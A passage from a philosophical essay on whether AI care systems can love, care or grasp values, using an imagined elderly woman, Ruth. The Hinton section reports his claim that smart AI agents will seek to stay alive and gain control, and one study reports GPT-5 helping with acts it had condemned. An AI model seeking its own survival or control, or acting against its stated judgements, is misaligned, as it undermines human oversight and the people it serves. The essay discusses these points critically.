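| Frankfurt | Concern for this particular person's good for its own sake, as a fixed part of one's will | Possibly, unless the lover must also benefit or suffer with the beloved |
| Velleman | An awareness of a person's value that lowers one's emotional defences | No, since it has no such defences |
| Kolodny | Valuing a relationship, and the other person because of it, with emotional vulnerability to both | No, although it could have a history with someone |
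| Helm and Jaworska | A consistent pattern of emotions that follows how the other person fares | No, unless the pattern counts without the feeling |
| Scheffler | Belief in a thing's worth, emotions about it, a sense that they are fitting, and reasons to act | In part: perhaps the belief and the reasons |
| Noddings | Receptive attention, a shift of motive to the other's needs, and the other's response | In part, depending on whether attention must include feeling with someone |
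| Tronto | Noticing a need, taking responsibility, doing the work and checking how the person receives it | Mostly, if people remain answerable |

### An exact copy of Ruth

Suppose a system always protects Ruth. Somebody takes her away and leaves an exact copy in her place, with the same bad hip, apparent memories and opinions. The system has information about the swap, but it protects the copy as it protected Ruth because everything it measures has stayed the same.

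Her daughter might pity the copy and even look after it, but unlike the system, she would want to know where her mother was. Frankfurt would say that the system's concern is like charity. For someone devoted to helping the sick, any sick person will do, whereas someone who loves a person cannot accept an equivalent substitute.

Velleman reaches the same conclusion using Kant's distinction between price and dignity. Something with a price can be replaced by something of equal value. A person has dignity, which calls for a response to her alone, without comparing her to anything else. On this view, Ruth's irreplaceability doesn't depend on her being unusual. If it did, a good enough copy could replace her. Kolodny would point to Ruth's shared history with her daughter, because the copy seems to remember bringing up the daughter but didn't do it.

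None of this shows that the system fails the test because it lacks feeling. A programmer could write the goal so that it refers to the woman who was living in the house on the first of March, and the system would then raise the alarm and search for her. Similarly, a courier has to deliver a particular parcel and not an identical one, but doesn't have to love it. So although failing the test is evidence against love, passing it is only very weak evidence that love is present.

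By Tronto's standard the system's behaviour might even be fine, as far as the woman in the bed is concerned. The copy has a bad hip too. Agency nurses transfer their attention from one patient to the next every working day, and patients would suffer if they couldn't. (The real Ruth, wherever she is, has gone without.)

The replica problem also applies to the carer. A company can run ten thousand copies of Ruth's system, or replace the underlying model overnight and keep the diary. On Kolodny's account, if Ruth has grown fond of her system, she may wonder whether the one she formed a relationship with is still there.

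### The companion with no life of its own

Some people already describe their relationships with chatbots as love. In an essay republished by Science 2.0, the philosophers Joel Krueger and Lucy Osler cite a survey of 1,012 American adults in which 28% claimed to have had at least one romantic relationship with an AI. There is some reason to doubt the figure, because a counselling firm ran the survey and "romantic relationship" can mean many things.

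Krueger and Osler think the kind of partner a chatbot imitates matters more than whether it is conscious. It never has a bad day, nobody has to ask how it is doing, and any interests it displays form around the user's. They call this devotion rather than love, and draw on Simone de Beauvoir's *The Second Sex*, which describes how society expected wives to give up their own projects for their husbands'. De Beauvoir called such a woman an "identity parasite". Krueger and Osler argue that a chatbot is a more perfect identity parasite because it has no projects to give up.

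On this view, being worshipped isn't good for people either. De Beauvoir called the worshipped person an idol, who settles for the safety of adoration instead of risking being known, and sometimes challenged, by an equal.

The argument assumes that love is a relationship between two people who each have a life. This is closest to Kolodny's view, and it fits Helm's idea that lovers come to value what the other values, which requires the other to value something. The argument works less well against Frankfurt. His purest case of love is a parent with an infant, where nobody expects equality, and his definition doesn't require a lover to have other interests. The wives de Beauvoir described may well have loved their husbands in his sense, however unjust the arrangement was.

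So Krueger and Osler give a good reason to think that a chatbot can't offer love between equals, but they don't show that it can't care for anyone. Ruth doesn't necessarily want to hear about her night nurse's divorce while she is being sick. She needs a carer who will tell her that the new tablets are making her dizzy, even when she'd rather hear that they aren't, and a chatbot that constantly flattered her would be bad at that. Krueger and Osler allow that agents with their own goals might be less devotional. For now that is speculation, and an agent whose goals competed with Ruth's would cause other problems.

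### Hinton's AI mothers

At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate known for his work on neural networks, proposed giving AI "maternal instincts" (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*). He said that any smart agent will soon acquire two subgoals, to stay alive and to get more control, and that people won't be able to dominate a machine much cleverer than they are. The only case he knew of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one was a baby controlling its mother. He therefore argued that developers should build machines that protect people as a mother protects her baby. He said most such machines wouldn't want to get rid of the instinct, because they wouldn't want us to die.

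Hinton's argument depends mostly on that last claim, which is very close to Frankfurt's view. Frankfurt describes a love so wholehearted that the lover couldn't bring himself to undermine it even if he had the means. Hinton needs a machine that cares in this way, since a superintelligent one presumably would have the means. Although he speaks of instinct, his plan depends on a fixed concern in the machine's will and would work just as well if the machine felt nothing. He doesn't explain how to build such a concern, and "most of them" isn't very reassuring, because an exception could be more powerful than all of us.

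The philosopher Paul Thagard objects that human maternal instincts are tied to chemistry, physiology and neural mechanisms that computers lack, according to Boran's summary in *AI's 'maternal instinct' reveals a narrow view of gender roles* (2026). Boran adds that machines can at best simulate caring, and that a simulation guarantees nothing about their behaviour once incentives change. National Geographic (2018) supports the biological part of the objection, describing the hormone oxytocin as one of the most powerful chemical drivers of maternal behaviour.

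Thagard's objection assumes something like Helm's and Jaworska's view, in which caring consists of emotions, and adds that emotions need a body. If Frankfurt is right, oxytocin is one way of producing concern and there might be others. Thagard could reply that oxytocin is part of the only mechanism we know produces concern, which is a fair warning against relying on an untested substitute. But there is no guarantee with people either, because parents with normal hormones sometimes neglect their children.

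Boran objects mainly to Hinton's picture of motherhood, which she calls sexist, in effect if not in intent, because it treats care as feminine and self-sacrifice as natural for women. She also notes that critics consider maternal instinct a myth that fits real pregnancies and caregiving badly. Harrison Dupré, in *The “Godfather of AI” Has a Bizarre Plan to Save Humanity*, also doubts that the instinct exists. If mothers' care depends heavily on their circumstances, Hinton's one example of the strong reliably serving the weak is less reliable than he needs.

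Hinton could answer the complaint about gender by dropping the word "mother", but it would be harder to remove the idea that people are in the position of a baby. According to Boran, he had also warned that a superintelligence might handle people the way an adult manages a three-year-old, with the equivalent of sweets. A loving mother also manages her three-year-old and decides on bedtime. Ruth, who is 84 and wants to stay in her house, might find it unbearable to be mothered by a system. Gopnik's column, which predates Hinton's proposal, describes care as turning a creature that can't make its own decisions into one that can. By that standard, a carer who keeps people as babies for ever has failed. Gopnik also describes people caring for intelligent machines, whereas Hinton proposes that the machines care for people.

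Fei-Fei Li, an AI researcher and old friend of Hinton's, publicly disagreed with him and called for "human-centred AI" that preserves people's dignity and agency. Boran wants governance and accountability, and she thinks the mother metaphor lets a small, privileged group of builders pass their moral responsibility to a machine. Her view is close to Tronto's account of care, in which somebody has to accept responsibility before the work begins. In Ruth's case, the first question is then who is responsible for the system when she falls: her daughter, the company that sells it or the company that trained the model.

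## Grasping a value: judging new cases and giving reasons

Whoever is responsible for Ruth's system will want to know whether it can tell care from neglect. Her daughter might try to make sure it can by adding "Neglecting my mother is wrong" to its instructions. The system could then repeat a true moral statement whenever anyone asked. But the new line wouldn't have helped in the week when Ruth stopped going outside, because the system would first have had to recognise that week as neglect.

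### Knowing that neglect is wrong

Pure moral testimony is a moral claim that comes without reasons, such as the daughter's new line. Alison Hills, a philosopher at Oxford, asks in *Moral Testimony* (2013) why people are uneasy about relying on it when they happily take a friend's word on whether animals can suffer. She accepts that testimony can give someone moral knowledge, but thinks it usually can't give them moral understanding, which also requires grasping why the claim is true.

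The same gap exists outside morality. Wei's *Better Understanding, Understanding Better* (2026) describes a child who knows from being told that faulty wiring caused a fire, but can't explain how. The child probably wouldn't notice the next dangerous plug.

Hills treats the grasp of reasons as a set of abilities. Suppose the moral claim is that Ruth was neglected that week, and the reason is that she had given up her garden and nobody asked her why. Someone who understands this accepts both the claim and the reason, and can normally do six things:

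1. **Follow someone else's explanation.** When the daughter explains what was wrong with the week, the system can see how her reason supports her conclusion.
2. **Explain it in their own words.** Ruth's son looks at the sensor log and thinks the week went well. The system can tell him why it didn't.
3. **Draw the conclusion from the reason.** The system learns only that Ruth has stopped gardening and that nobody has asked why. It concludes that someone is neglecting her, although nobody has used the word.
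4. **Draw a similar conclusion from a similar reason.** The system has been ordering all the groceries, so Ruth no longer walks to the shop, where she had her only regular conversation. It sees that this is a kind of neglect too, even though the fridge is full.
5. **Find the reason, given the conclusion.** Told that Ruth was neglected that week, the system mentions the garden and the question nobody asked, and not the late delivery of her vitamins.
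6. **Find the reason in a similar case.** Told that something is wrong with the grocery arrangement, it mentions the lost conversation and not the delivery charge.

The fourth and sixth abilities separate understanding from merely knowing the reason. The system might know exactly why the first week was bad, because the daughter explained it, and still miss the problem with the groceries. In *Cognitivism about Moral Judgement*, Hills (2015) gives the example that someone who understands why giving to charity is good can also say what follows if the charity turns out to be inefficient. Hills compares this ability to practical skills such as swimming, which people learn by practising rather than by being told.

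Hills also discusses the philosopher Karen Jones's example of Peter, who sincerely opposes sexism and can recognise blatant cases. He sometimes sees that a subtler case is sexist once someone explains it, but he can't work out how to apply the word to the next one. Jones thinks Peter should take women's word for whether something is sexist. A carer with poor judgement, human or machine, might also do well to ask others and take their word.

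It is hard to predict which of the abilities on Hills's list a language model has learned, and the only way to find out is to test it. The rankings used to train a reward model are close to pure testimony, because they record which answer people preferred but not why. But the text that a language model learns from first is full of reasons, because people write at length about why somebody was neglected and whose fault it was.

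*Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* argues that moral understanding is simply the ability to know right from wrong, and that Hills's list is too narrow, partly because it can't explain why first-hand experience matters. Both accounts treat understanding as an ability, so memorising verdicts isn't enough on either. The list also barely covers knowing what to do next. A system could explain perfectly why Ruth was neglected without realising that it should ask her what is wrong.

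### What kind acts have in common

"Neglectful" is a thick concept, which means it describes and evaluates at once. If the son calls his sister neglectful, he both describes what she did and criticises her for it. If he called her "bad", he would only be criticising her, and if he called her "absent", he would only be describing her.

Non-cognitivists, who think that value judgements express attitudes and not beliefs, often hold that a thick concept consists of a description and an evaluation. "Kind", for example, would combine some description with approval. Croom, in *Thick Concepts, Non-Cognitivism, and Wittgenstein's Rule-Following Considerations*, explains that on this view, if the description has a pattern of its own, people can master it without making the evaluation. A visitor who saw no point in kindness could still learn which acts the locals call kind, just as he could learn which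 birds they call finches.

The philosopher John McDowell argued that he couldn't. Bringing Ruth soup is kind, but so is leaving her alone when she wants to cry. Telling her the truth about her tablets is kind, and perhaps saying nothing about her singing is too. If we described these acts only by their movements, words and results, we would find nothing that they share and unkind acts lack. Philosophers call this the shapelessness of thick concepts.

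McDowell's argument uses a point from Ludwig Wittgenstein about following rules. Any finite list of examples fits more than one rule. The series 2, 4, 6, 8 fits the rule "add two", but it also fits "add two up to a thousand and four after that". People continue the series in the same way because they share a sense of what counts as doing the same thing again. McDowell thought that, for the word "kind", this shared sense comes from an evaluative outlook, which includes seeing why kindness matters. Someone who doesn't share that outlook could memorise every past case and still not know how to judge the next one.

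Roberts (2011), in *Shapelessness and the Thick*, argues that anyone who thinks thick concepts can't be split must also accept holism and particularism. Roughly, this means that a feature that makes one act better can make another worse, and that no set of general principles settles which. For example, honesty can make one remark kind and another cruel. Many philosophers find this hard to accept as a theory of morality.

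The obvious reply is that a pattern can exist even if nobody can state it. Children learn "kind" from a limited number of examples and mostly agree with other people about new ones, so something in the examples must be guiding them. Many purely descriptive words are just as hard to define. It is hard to say what a throne, a beanbag and a bar stool have in common without mentioning chairs or seats, but people still recognise chairs, and neural networks have learned to do so from pictures.

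A language model resembles McDowell's outsider. If it applies "kind" correctly to new cases without having concern for anyone, it does what he said an outsider could not, and I think that would count against part of his argument. McDowell's defenders could answer that the model is an unusual outsider, because it learned from the writings of people who do see the point of kindness and who had already sorted millions of cases. It may have learned the pattern of their evaluations rather than a separate description underlying them. So it might still be impossible to split "kind" into a description and an evaluation, even if a system can follow an evaluative outlook without sharing it, much as anthropologists can follow the customs of people they live among.

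All of this assumes that the model does get new cases right, including the subtle ones that defeated Peter.

### Values that nobody mentions

A value is easier to recognise when somebody names it. *Strong and weak alignment of large language models with human values* (Khamassi, Nahon and Chatila, 2024) distinguishes two ways a system could fit human values. A weakly aligned system appears to respect a value without understanding what it means to people. For example, it could protect Ruth's privacy by refusing to disclose anything on a list of personal data. No such list exists for her dignity, so protecting it would require a strongly aligned system, which understands what human values are, reasons about people's intentions and represents the effects of actions. Such a system could notice a threat to a value nobody had mentioned.

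Khamassi and colleagues also asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot seven questions in 2023 and early 2024. The three systems answered direct questions about dignity correctly but nearly always missed the problem when a scenario only implied that a value was at risk. Developers have long since replaced those models, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

More recent work suggests that even small models can detect some values that a text doesn't name. In *BACH-V*, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) studied ten values, including equality, courage and curiosity, in six open models with 3 to 9 billion weights. For each value, they collected 800 short passages of abstract discussion, half about the value and half about something else. GPT-4o scored every word from 0 to 6 for relevance to the value. The researchers then trained a very simple probe to predict those scores from the internal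 activity of the model under study. The probe multiplies each number in the activity by a weight, adds the results, and treats any negative total as zero.

The researchers had trained each probe only on abstract discussion, then tested it on between 80 and 170 descriptions of concrete events per value. In one example, children find a hidden diary in an attic and spend hours working out the faded writing. The passage is about curiosity but doesn't contain the word. In all six models, the probes responded more strongly to events that matched their own value than to events that matched other values. They did the same with passages of reasoning about a decision.

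Zhang and colleagues then altered the activity directly to see whether the model's answers would change, as the researchers who flipped squares in Othello-GPT had done. They replaced the activity x with x + αkw, where w is the set of weights in the probe, k is a scaling factor and α sets the strength of the change. They picked events that the model was unsure about, which it judged relevant to the value about half the time on average. A positive α raised that share and a negative α lowered it. The intervention also changed which of two actions the model chose, such as searching for hidden treasure or going home safely.

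The same push did not change the model's judgements of abstract passages. Zhang and colleagues suggest that abstract values may work as stable anchors inside the model. A more mundane explanation, which they partly acknowledge, is that the model was already nearly certain about the abstract passages, so its judgements had little room to change, whereas the researchers had removed the clear-cut cases from the events.

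I think the experiment is good evidence that these models connect talk about a value with events that involve it, which is part of what Hills's third and fourth abilities require. Zhang and colleagues call this genuine value understanding, which seems too strong. GPT-4o scored the training passages and wrote many of the test ones, and three other language models provided the outside check, so the study mostly shows agreement among models. The probes also measure whether a value is relevant, not whether anyone is living up to it. A story about an abandoned old woman is extremely relevant to care, so a similar probe in Ruth's system might respond just as strongly in the week she was neglected as in the week her daughter came to stay.

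### Emotional-intelligence tests

Other researchers have given language models tests that psychologists designed for people. In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave six models five such tests in December 2024 and January 2025. The models were ChatGPT-4, ChatGPT-o1, Copilot 365, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3, and each took every test ten times.

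Two of the tests are about what someone in a short story is feeling. In one item, an unpleasant supervisor leaves Alfonso's workplace, and the options for how Alfonso feels include joy, regret and relief. The other three are about how best to handle an emotion. For example, Surbhi starts a new job where nobody is particularly friendly, and the options include concentrating on his work, leaving, and making an effort to talk to people.

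The six models averaged 81% across the five tests, while people averaged 56% in the studies that first validated the tests. On the test that includes Surbhi, the models scored 78% and people 52%. The lowest-scoring model averaged 76% overall, so the high average didn't depend on one exceptional model.

The human scores came from people, largely students, who had taken the tests years earlier. The questions for several of the tests are also available online, so the models' training data may have included them. The second half of the study partly addresses this concern. Schlegel and colleagues asked ChatGPT-4 to write new questions for each test, along with the correct answers. They then gave the old and new versions to 467 people, who found them about equally difficult. Separate raters judged that 88% of the new scenarios were not very similar to any of the originals. Writing a new scenario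 and saying which response would help is harder to do from memory than choosing a listed answer, and it is closer to what Hills means by handling similar cases.

Nobody seems to have repeated the comparison with current models, which would probably score higher. A higher score wouldn't be much more evidence about care, though, because the right answers came from experts or psychological theories and are supposed to hold for anyone in that situation. A carer has to know what would help one particular person. For example, the textbook response to a lonely woman of 84 might be to suggest a lunch club, but that wouldn't suit Ruth, who can't stand them.

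### Verdicts without reasons

People often fail parts of Hills's list themselves. Someone may be sure that an act is wrong but unable to say why, which psychologists call "moral dumbfounding". Researchers usually provoke it with a taboo act that harms nobody, such as eating a pet that has already died. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* notes that dumbfounding is common, and that even professional philosophers' judgements about imaginary cases can shift with arbitrary details such as the order of presentation.

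*Would ChatGPT Let Me Eat My Dead Dog?* used stories of this kind to test GPT-4o, o1-Preview and GPT-5. The models judged the acts much as people do, though they condemned them slightly less and were less inclined to prevent them. As with people, the models' judgements of how wrong an act was followed how much it "bothered" them rather than how much harm they thought it did. The paper presents this as evidence that a system can learn the pattern of human moral intuition from language alone.

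That result is striking for the dispute about thick concepts, because an outsider would struggle to predict disgust at eating a dead pet. But a model can copy an intuition without understanding why it is correct, or whether it is. People may have a good reason for the reaction that they have trouble putting into words, perhaps to do with loyalty to the dog. If they don't, the models have learned a human mistake. Suppose Ruth keeps her husband's ashes in a biscuit tin by the kettle and says good morning to them. Some people would find this disturbing, though it does no harm and may comfort her a great deal. A system that judged by what bothers people might report it to her daughter as a cause for concern.

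In a second experiment, GPT-5 acted as an agent and frequently helped with acts it had just condemned. It always refused in a control scenario with openly malicious intent. So its verdicts predicted its actions poorly, at least where nobody would be harmed.

### Right answers and right reasons

Immanuel Kant described two shopkeepers who give their customers the right change, one out of duty and the other because honesty is good for business. Hills adds a shopkeeper who does so only because somebody said it was right. A customer can't tell which reason a shopkeeper has by counting the change.

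Tests that check only a model's answers have the same weakness. *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Nature, February 2026), by Haas, Bridgers and Manzini with colleagues at Google DeepMind and several universities, distinguishes moral performance from moral competence. Performance is producing morally appropriate outputs, while competence is producing them because of the considerations that make them appropriate. The difference matters in practice. For example, a shopkeeper who is honest for the sake of business may stop being honest when honesty is no longer profitable. Haas and colleagues expect evidence of competence to be the best evidence that a model will keep behaving well in a wide range of situations.

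One obstacle to finding such evidence is that a model may reproduce moral reasoning without doing any, which they call the facsimile problem. According to UAB Reporter (2026), which interviewed the philosopher and co-author Joshua May, models have in effect already seen the standard moral test questions and what experts wrote about them. May and his co-authors therefore want testers to invent questions that no model has seen. Their example involves artificial insemination and a very tangled family tree, presumably so that a model that only matches patterns will mistake it for incest.

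Models' answers also change when they shouldn't. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that replacing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)" affected a model's moral judgements. They concluded that earlier findings about which moral views models hold could not be upheld. Haas and colleagues mention a study in which models gave substantially different, and sometimes opposite, answers when the same question was multiple-choice instead of asking for a brief reply. Someone who judged by the reasons would give the same answer both times. People are also inconsistent in this way, so inconsistency doesn't prove that a model has no grasp of the reasons, but it does make a single right answer weak evidence that the model grasps them.

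The roadmap's remedy is to vary the details of a case one at a time. A competent model would change its verdict when the detail matters and keep it otherwise. For example, it would judge that lying to a spouse is usually wrong but fine if the lie protects a surprise party, and moving the lie from Monday to Tuesday would not change its verdict.

Ruth's system would be fairly easy to test this way. The testers could keep the sensor readings the same and change only the reason she stayed indoors. In one version, she is frightened of the icy path. In the other, an old friend has come to stay and they have been talking all week. The system should treat the first week as a cause for concern and leave her alone in the second. If it treats the two weeks alike, it is responding to the sensor readings and not to how she is. If its answer changes when the testers rename the back-door sensor, it has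 a different fault, because the name has no bearing on how she is.

Most existing tests are easier than this. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) criticises the field for relying too much on prepackaged moral scenarios. In such scenarios somebody has already picked out the relevant facts, whereas Ruth's system would have to find the important one among weeks of grocery orders and motion readings. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar) adds that the tests give too much weight to a model's verdicts and too little to its reasoning.

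May doesn't think current systems are morally competent, though he thinks future ones might be. The Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, an essay by a moral and political philosopher, is more favourable. It argues that the leading models' behaviour over a huge number of uses is itself evidence of real skill at a certain kind of reasoning about what one ought to do. These views are compatible, because a system could be very good at some things on Hills's list and bad at others.

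There is some evidence for this. The blog post *How LLMs Reason About Morality (Not Like You)* reports a study by Chiu and colleagues that scored models on separate parts of moral reasoning. The models averaged 77.5% on avoiding harmful recommendations, but only 41.5% on weighing competing considerations and justifying the trade-off. The post's example is a manager deciding whether to dismiss a weak member of a small team when the others would then have to do that person's work. Looking after Ruth mostly involves weighing considerations in this way. If she asks whether she should go out to the roses after a frost, a system that avoids harm well but weighs considerations badly will tell her to stay inside, and will probably give her the same advice the next day.

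## Whether love can be understood without having felt it

If Ruth's system keeps telling her to stay indoors after a frost, she may well snap that it has never loved a garden. She would be right, but this may not explain the bad advice, even if many people would think it did. Her doctor may never have loved a garden either, and he might still see why she needs hers. Philosophers have mostly used the example of colours to discuss how much one can know about a feeling without having had it.

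### Mary's room

In 1982 the philosopher Frank Jackson imagined Mary, a scientist who has to study the world from a black-and-white room through a black-and-white television. She learns every physical fact about colour vision, including which wavelengths from the sky stimulate the eye and how the brain then produces the words "The sky is blue." One day she leaves the room and sees something red. Jackson thought it obvious that she then learns what it is like to see red. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Qualia* cites a survey in which 82% of respondents agreed that Mary doesn't know this before she leaves the room.

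Jackson argued against physicalism, the view that everything is physical. Mary had all the physical information but still lacked some information, so he concluded that not all information is physical. Whether or not he was right, study alone doesn't seem to give Mary experiential knowledge, which is the point that matters for love.

The matching case for love is someone who has read every love letter, novel and brain-scanning study but has never loved anyone. In 1958, Herbert Feigl described a similar case, a Martian who has no compassion but can predict everything people do and say at a ceremony for the war dead. Feigl thought the Martian would still lack the kind of empathy that depends on having had such feelings. A language model also predicts what people say, though much less reliably, and it may have no feelings to draw on either.

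Love isn't much like red, however. Seeing red takes a moment, whereas a mother's love for her son lasts for years and, if Frankfurt is right, consists mainly in what she wants for him and treats as a reason to act. So Mary's case applies only to the part of love that people feel. Mary can also learn what red looks like by leaving her room. If a machine can't feel anything, no experience we could give it would teach it what love feels like.

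### What Mary gains

Philosophers give four main answers to what Mary gains, and each has different consequences for a machine that has read everything about love.

Jackson's answer was that experience teaches a new fact. If he was right, some truths about love aren't in any book, and the machine would miss them however much it read. But its advice wouldn't necessarily be worse. Feigl's Martian lacks the same truths and still predicts everyone's behaviour, because it knows everything else. Ruth's system has other gaps in its knowledge, and for a carer with such gaps, having felt something may allow predictions that would otherwise take a lot of study.

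Many physicalists say instead that Mary comes to know **an old fact in a new way**. Suppose John is in Amsterdam but has forgotten that he is John, and thinks he is in Venice. He may still know that John is in Amsterdam. When his memory returns, he thinks "I am in Amsterdam", which is the same fact, but now he can use it to find his hotel. On this view, the machine could know every fact about love without knowing those facts the way a lover does.

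David Lewis and Laurence Nemirow thought that Mary gains the ability to imagine, remember and recognise the experience of red, but learns no new information. On this view, the machine would lack certain abilities, but others might partly substitute for them. For example, it might recognise love in a letter and predict what the writer will do next without imagining itself in the writer's place.

Earl Conee objected to this answer with the case of Martha, who can visualise any shade that lies between two shades she has seen. She has never seen cherry red, but she knows that it is midway between burgundy and fire red. She can therefore imagine it, but she doesn't know what it is like until she actually does so. If that is right, being able to imagine a colour is different from knowing what it is like.

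Conee's own answer was that Mary gains **acquaintance** with red. She already knew every fact about it and now experiences it directly, much as a biographer might finally meet her subject. On this view, the machine could know every fact about love without ever having encountered it. It is hard to see how that alone would make its advice worse. Defenders of Jackson reply that acquaintance with red lets Mary learn a new fact about it, such as that a particular experience has that quality.

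Dennett doubted that Mary would learn anything. He thought that if someone tried to trick her with a blue banana, her complete physical knowledge would let her notice it was the wrong colour. Even if he is right about Mary, his argument doesn't extend to a language model, which has learned only from what people happened to record.

Having had an experience isn't enough to understand it in other people either. Martine Nida-Rümelin imagined Marianna, who leaves a black-and-white world for one with coloured furniture and abstract paintings but no view of the sky. Marianna has now seen blue, but if she is shown red, blue, green and yellow slides, she can't tell which one matches the sky as other people see it. Similarly, a carer who has felt both boredom and grief might not know which of them Ruth is feeling when she goes quiet after lunch. The carer has to work that out, and a machine might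 be able to do so without having felt either.

### A value that nobody can fill in

L. A. Paul applied Mary's case to the decision to have a child. An experience is epistemically transformative if it teaches someone what they couldn't have learned without it, and personally transformative if it changes what they care about. In *Changing the World is a Group Project* (2025), an episode of the Mind & Life Podcast, the psychologist Molly Crockett explains Paul's distinction with the example of durian, a fruit whose taste is hard to describe to anyone who hasn't tried it. Tasting it teaches people something new but rarely changes what they care about. *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* (Paul, 2015) argues that having a first child usually does both.

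Couples often decide whether to have a child by imagining what it would be like. Decision theory would have them list the possible outcomes, give each one a probability p and a value v, and add up the results:

expected value of having a child = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + …

Suppose a woman deciding whether to have a child considers just two outcomes, delight and misery. From surveys of parents, she might put the probability of delight at 0.9. But she also needs numbers for how good the delight would be and how bad the misery would be. Paul argues that she can't rationally choose even rough numbers, because they depend on what having her own child is like, and she can't know that yet. Without them, she can't compare having a child with remaining childless, so she can't rationally choose either on this basis.

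Decision theorists have rules for choosing under ignorance, but the common ones deal with unknown probabilities and still require knowing how good or bad each outcome would be. Under the "maximin" rule, one picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Paul imagines a diner in the American Midwest who uses it to choose a plain steak over an unusual seafood dish. This works because the diner has eaten bad seafood before. Someone who has never tasted Vegemite can list "delicious" and "disgusting" as possible outcomes, but doesn't know how intense either would be.

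Paul criticises only decisions based on what an experience will be like. She sets moral reasons aside and accepts that people can choose on other grounds.

A carer's problem also differs slightly from the couple's. Ruth's system has to know how much something matters to Ruth, not how the system itself would find it. If a stranger has already helped her bathe, she can say how much she minded. But if she is deciding whether to move to a care home, she is in the same position as Paul's couple, and neither she nor the system knows what value to put in the calculation.

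### Testimony and imagination

Paul argues that no amount of testimony from parents can teach someone what having a child is like, and that babysitting isn't similar enough to help. She thinks that even a perfect duplicate of you who had a child first probably couldn't tell you enough.

But testimony might tell someone how good or bad an experience is without telling them what it is like. Most people have never had a kidney stone, but they have good reason to avoid one, because people who have had them say the pain is terrible. Even if they still don't know how intense the pain is, as Paul would say, "much worse than breaking my leg" is useful to anyone who has broken a leg. A machine that has never felt anything can't compare the pain with any of its own. It can still learn that most people would rather break a leg than have a kidney stone, and for many decisions that ranking is enough.

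The reply from testimony also depends on what the values in the calculation represent. Paul assumes that they measure something real in a person's mind, such as the strength of a preference. Another common view is that they only summarise the choices a person would make. Suppose Ruth would accept a 10% risk of another fall to keep gardening, but not a 30% risk. Her choices show roughly how much the garden is worth to her compared with avoiding a fall. A system could learn this without knowing what gardening or falling is like. It couldn't do the same for the care home, because Ruth's own choice would be a guess.

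According to the Templeton Foundation, Paul and a colleague named Xie are surveying people before and after they become parents to see whether they feel they learned something profound that they couldn't have learned otherwise. The survey could show how common this feeling is, though parents might be wrong about what they could have learned in other ways.

Amy Kind thinks that Paul and Lewis underestimate imagination. In *What Imagination Teaches* (2020), she argues that skilled imaginers can sometimes use "imaginative scaffolding" to learn about experiences they haven't had, even radically unfamiliar ones. In *Learning to Imagine* (2022), she treats imagining as a skill that people can improve with training. Martha is a simple example, since she has never seen cherry red but can imagine it from the shades on either side. A childless man might start with the ten minutes when he lost his niece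 in a department store, and try to imagine being responsible for her every day for eighteen years. He could easily get it wrong. But Kind claims only that fewer experiences are beyond imagination than Paul supposes, and she agrees that experience is still the best teacher.

This argument defends childless people better than it defends machines. Martha needs to have seen burgundy and fire red, and the man needs to have felt his ten minutes of panic. A system that has never felt anything would have only descriptions to build on.

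### Knowing "from within"

In May 2026 Pope Leo XIV published *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical (a formal letter on Church teaching) about artificial intelligence. He writes in paragraph 99 that AI systems have no body, feel no joy or pain, and "do not know from within what love, work, friendship or responsibility mean". He adds that they don't understand what they produce because they lack the emotional, relational and spiritual perspective through which people grow in wisdom.

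If machines feel nothing, then he is right that they don't know love from within. But his stronger claim, that they don't understand what they produce, follows only if understanding requires that inner knowledge. The closest he comes to arguing for this is in paragraph 114, where he writes that people learn to care for one another through lived experience, such as reading to a child or keeping an old person company. He adds that people grow through mistakes and forgiveness, whereas a machine adapts statistically to data. This is a plausible account of how people learn to care, but it doesn't rule out learning some of the same things another way. A system that can tell why Ruth's week indoors was bad understands something about care, however it learned it.

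Leo XIV also accepts that imitations of empathy and even love can be "genuinely helpful", though he worries that people who rely on them may lose the desire for real relationships. In Harvard Thinking's *When lonely hearts turn to AI*, Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School reports that people felt less lonely after talking to a chatbot designed to be caring, but that the benefit was gone by the next day.

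Crockett, who teaches meditation as well as psychology, reaches a similar conclusion from Buddhism. In *What AI Can't Know*, Crockett writes that ethical wisdom is embodied and relational, that people cultivate it "warm hand to warm hand", and that nobody can program compassion. Crockett describes an afternoon spent lying under aspens with the Zen teacher Joan Halifax, a few days before Halifax's heart surgery, and writes that "you can't lie in the grass with a chatbot", though Halifax may one day have a digital avatar.

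Crockett had described a more direct comparison on the Mind & Life Podcast. Crockett once asked the Dalai Lama in person about the role of outrage in social justice movements, and later put the same question to a chatbot that imitates him. The chatbot gave a sensible answer about compassion for both the people who suffer and those who cause the suffering. Crockett then watched a video of the real meeting, expecting a much wiser answer, and was surprised by how little the words conveyed. The Dalai Lama had compared the situation to a teacher who should correct a misbehaving student with love and not anger. But at the time Crockett had felt the answer in "my very bones". Crockett concluded that words alone can't pass on such a teaching, and that a chatbot can't either because it has no mortal, vulnerable body.

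It is to Crockett's credit that the story includes the disappointing video. But it is hard to know what to make of the feeling. Crockett may have learned something that the words left out, as Mary does when she sees red. It is also possible that meeting a revered teacher in a hushed room produces a strong sense of understanding whatever he says. In the same interview, Crockett warns that AI can give scientists an illusion of understanding, and people can have such illusions without AI. One way to check would be to see whether someone judges new cases better after such a meeting, which one person's memory can't establish. And even if a chatbot can't pass on wisdom as a person can, that is a limit on its teaching and doesn't settle what it knows. (Whether values come from having a body with needs in the first place is a separate question.)

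### The midwife with no children

Many people understand things they haven't experienced. Knut Nordby specialised in colour vision but couldn't see any colour. A midwife may have attended two thousand births without having had a child herself, and a grief counsellor may never have lost anyone close.

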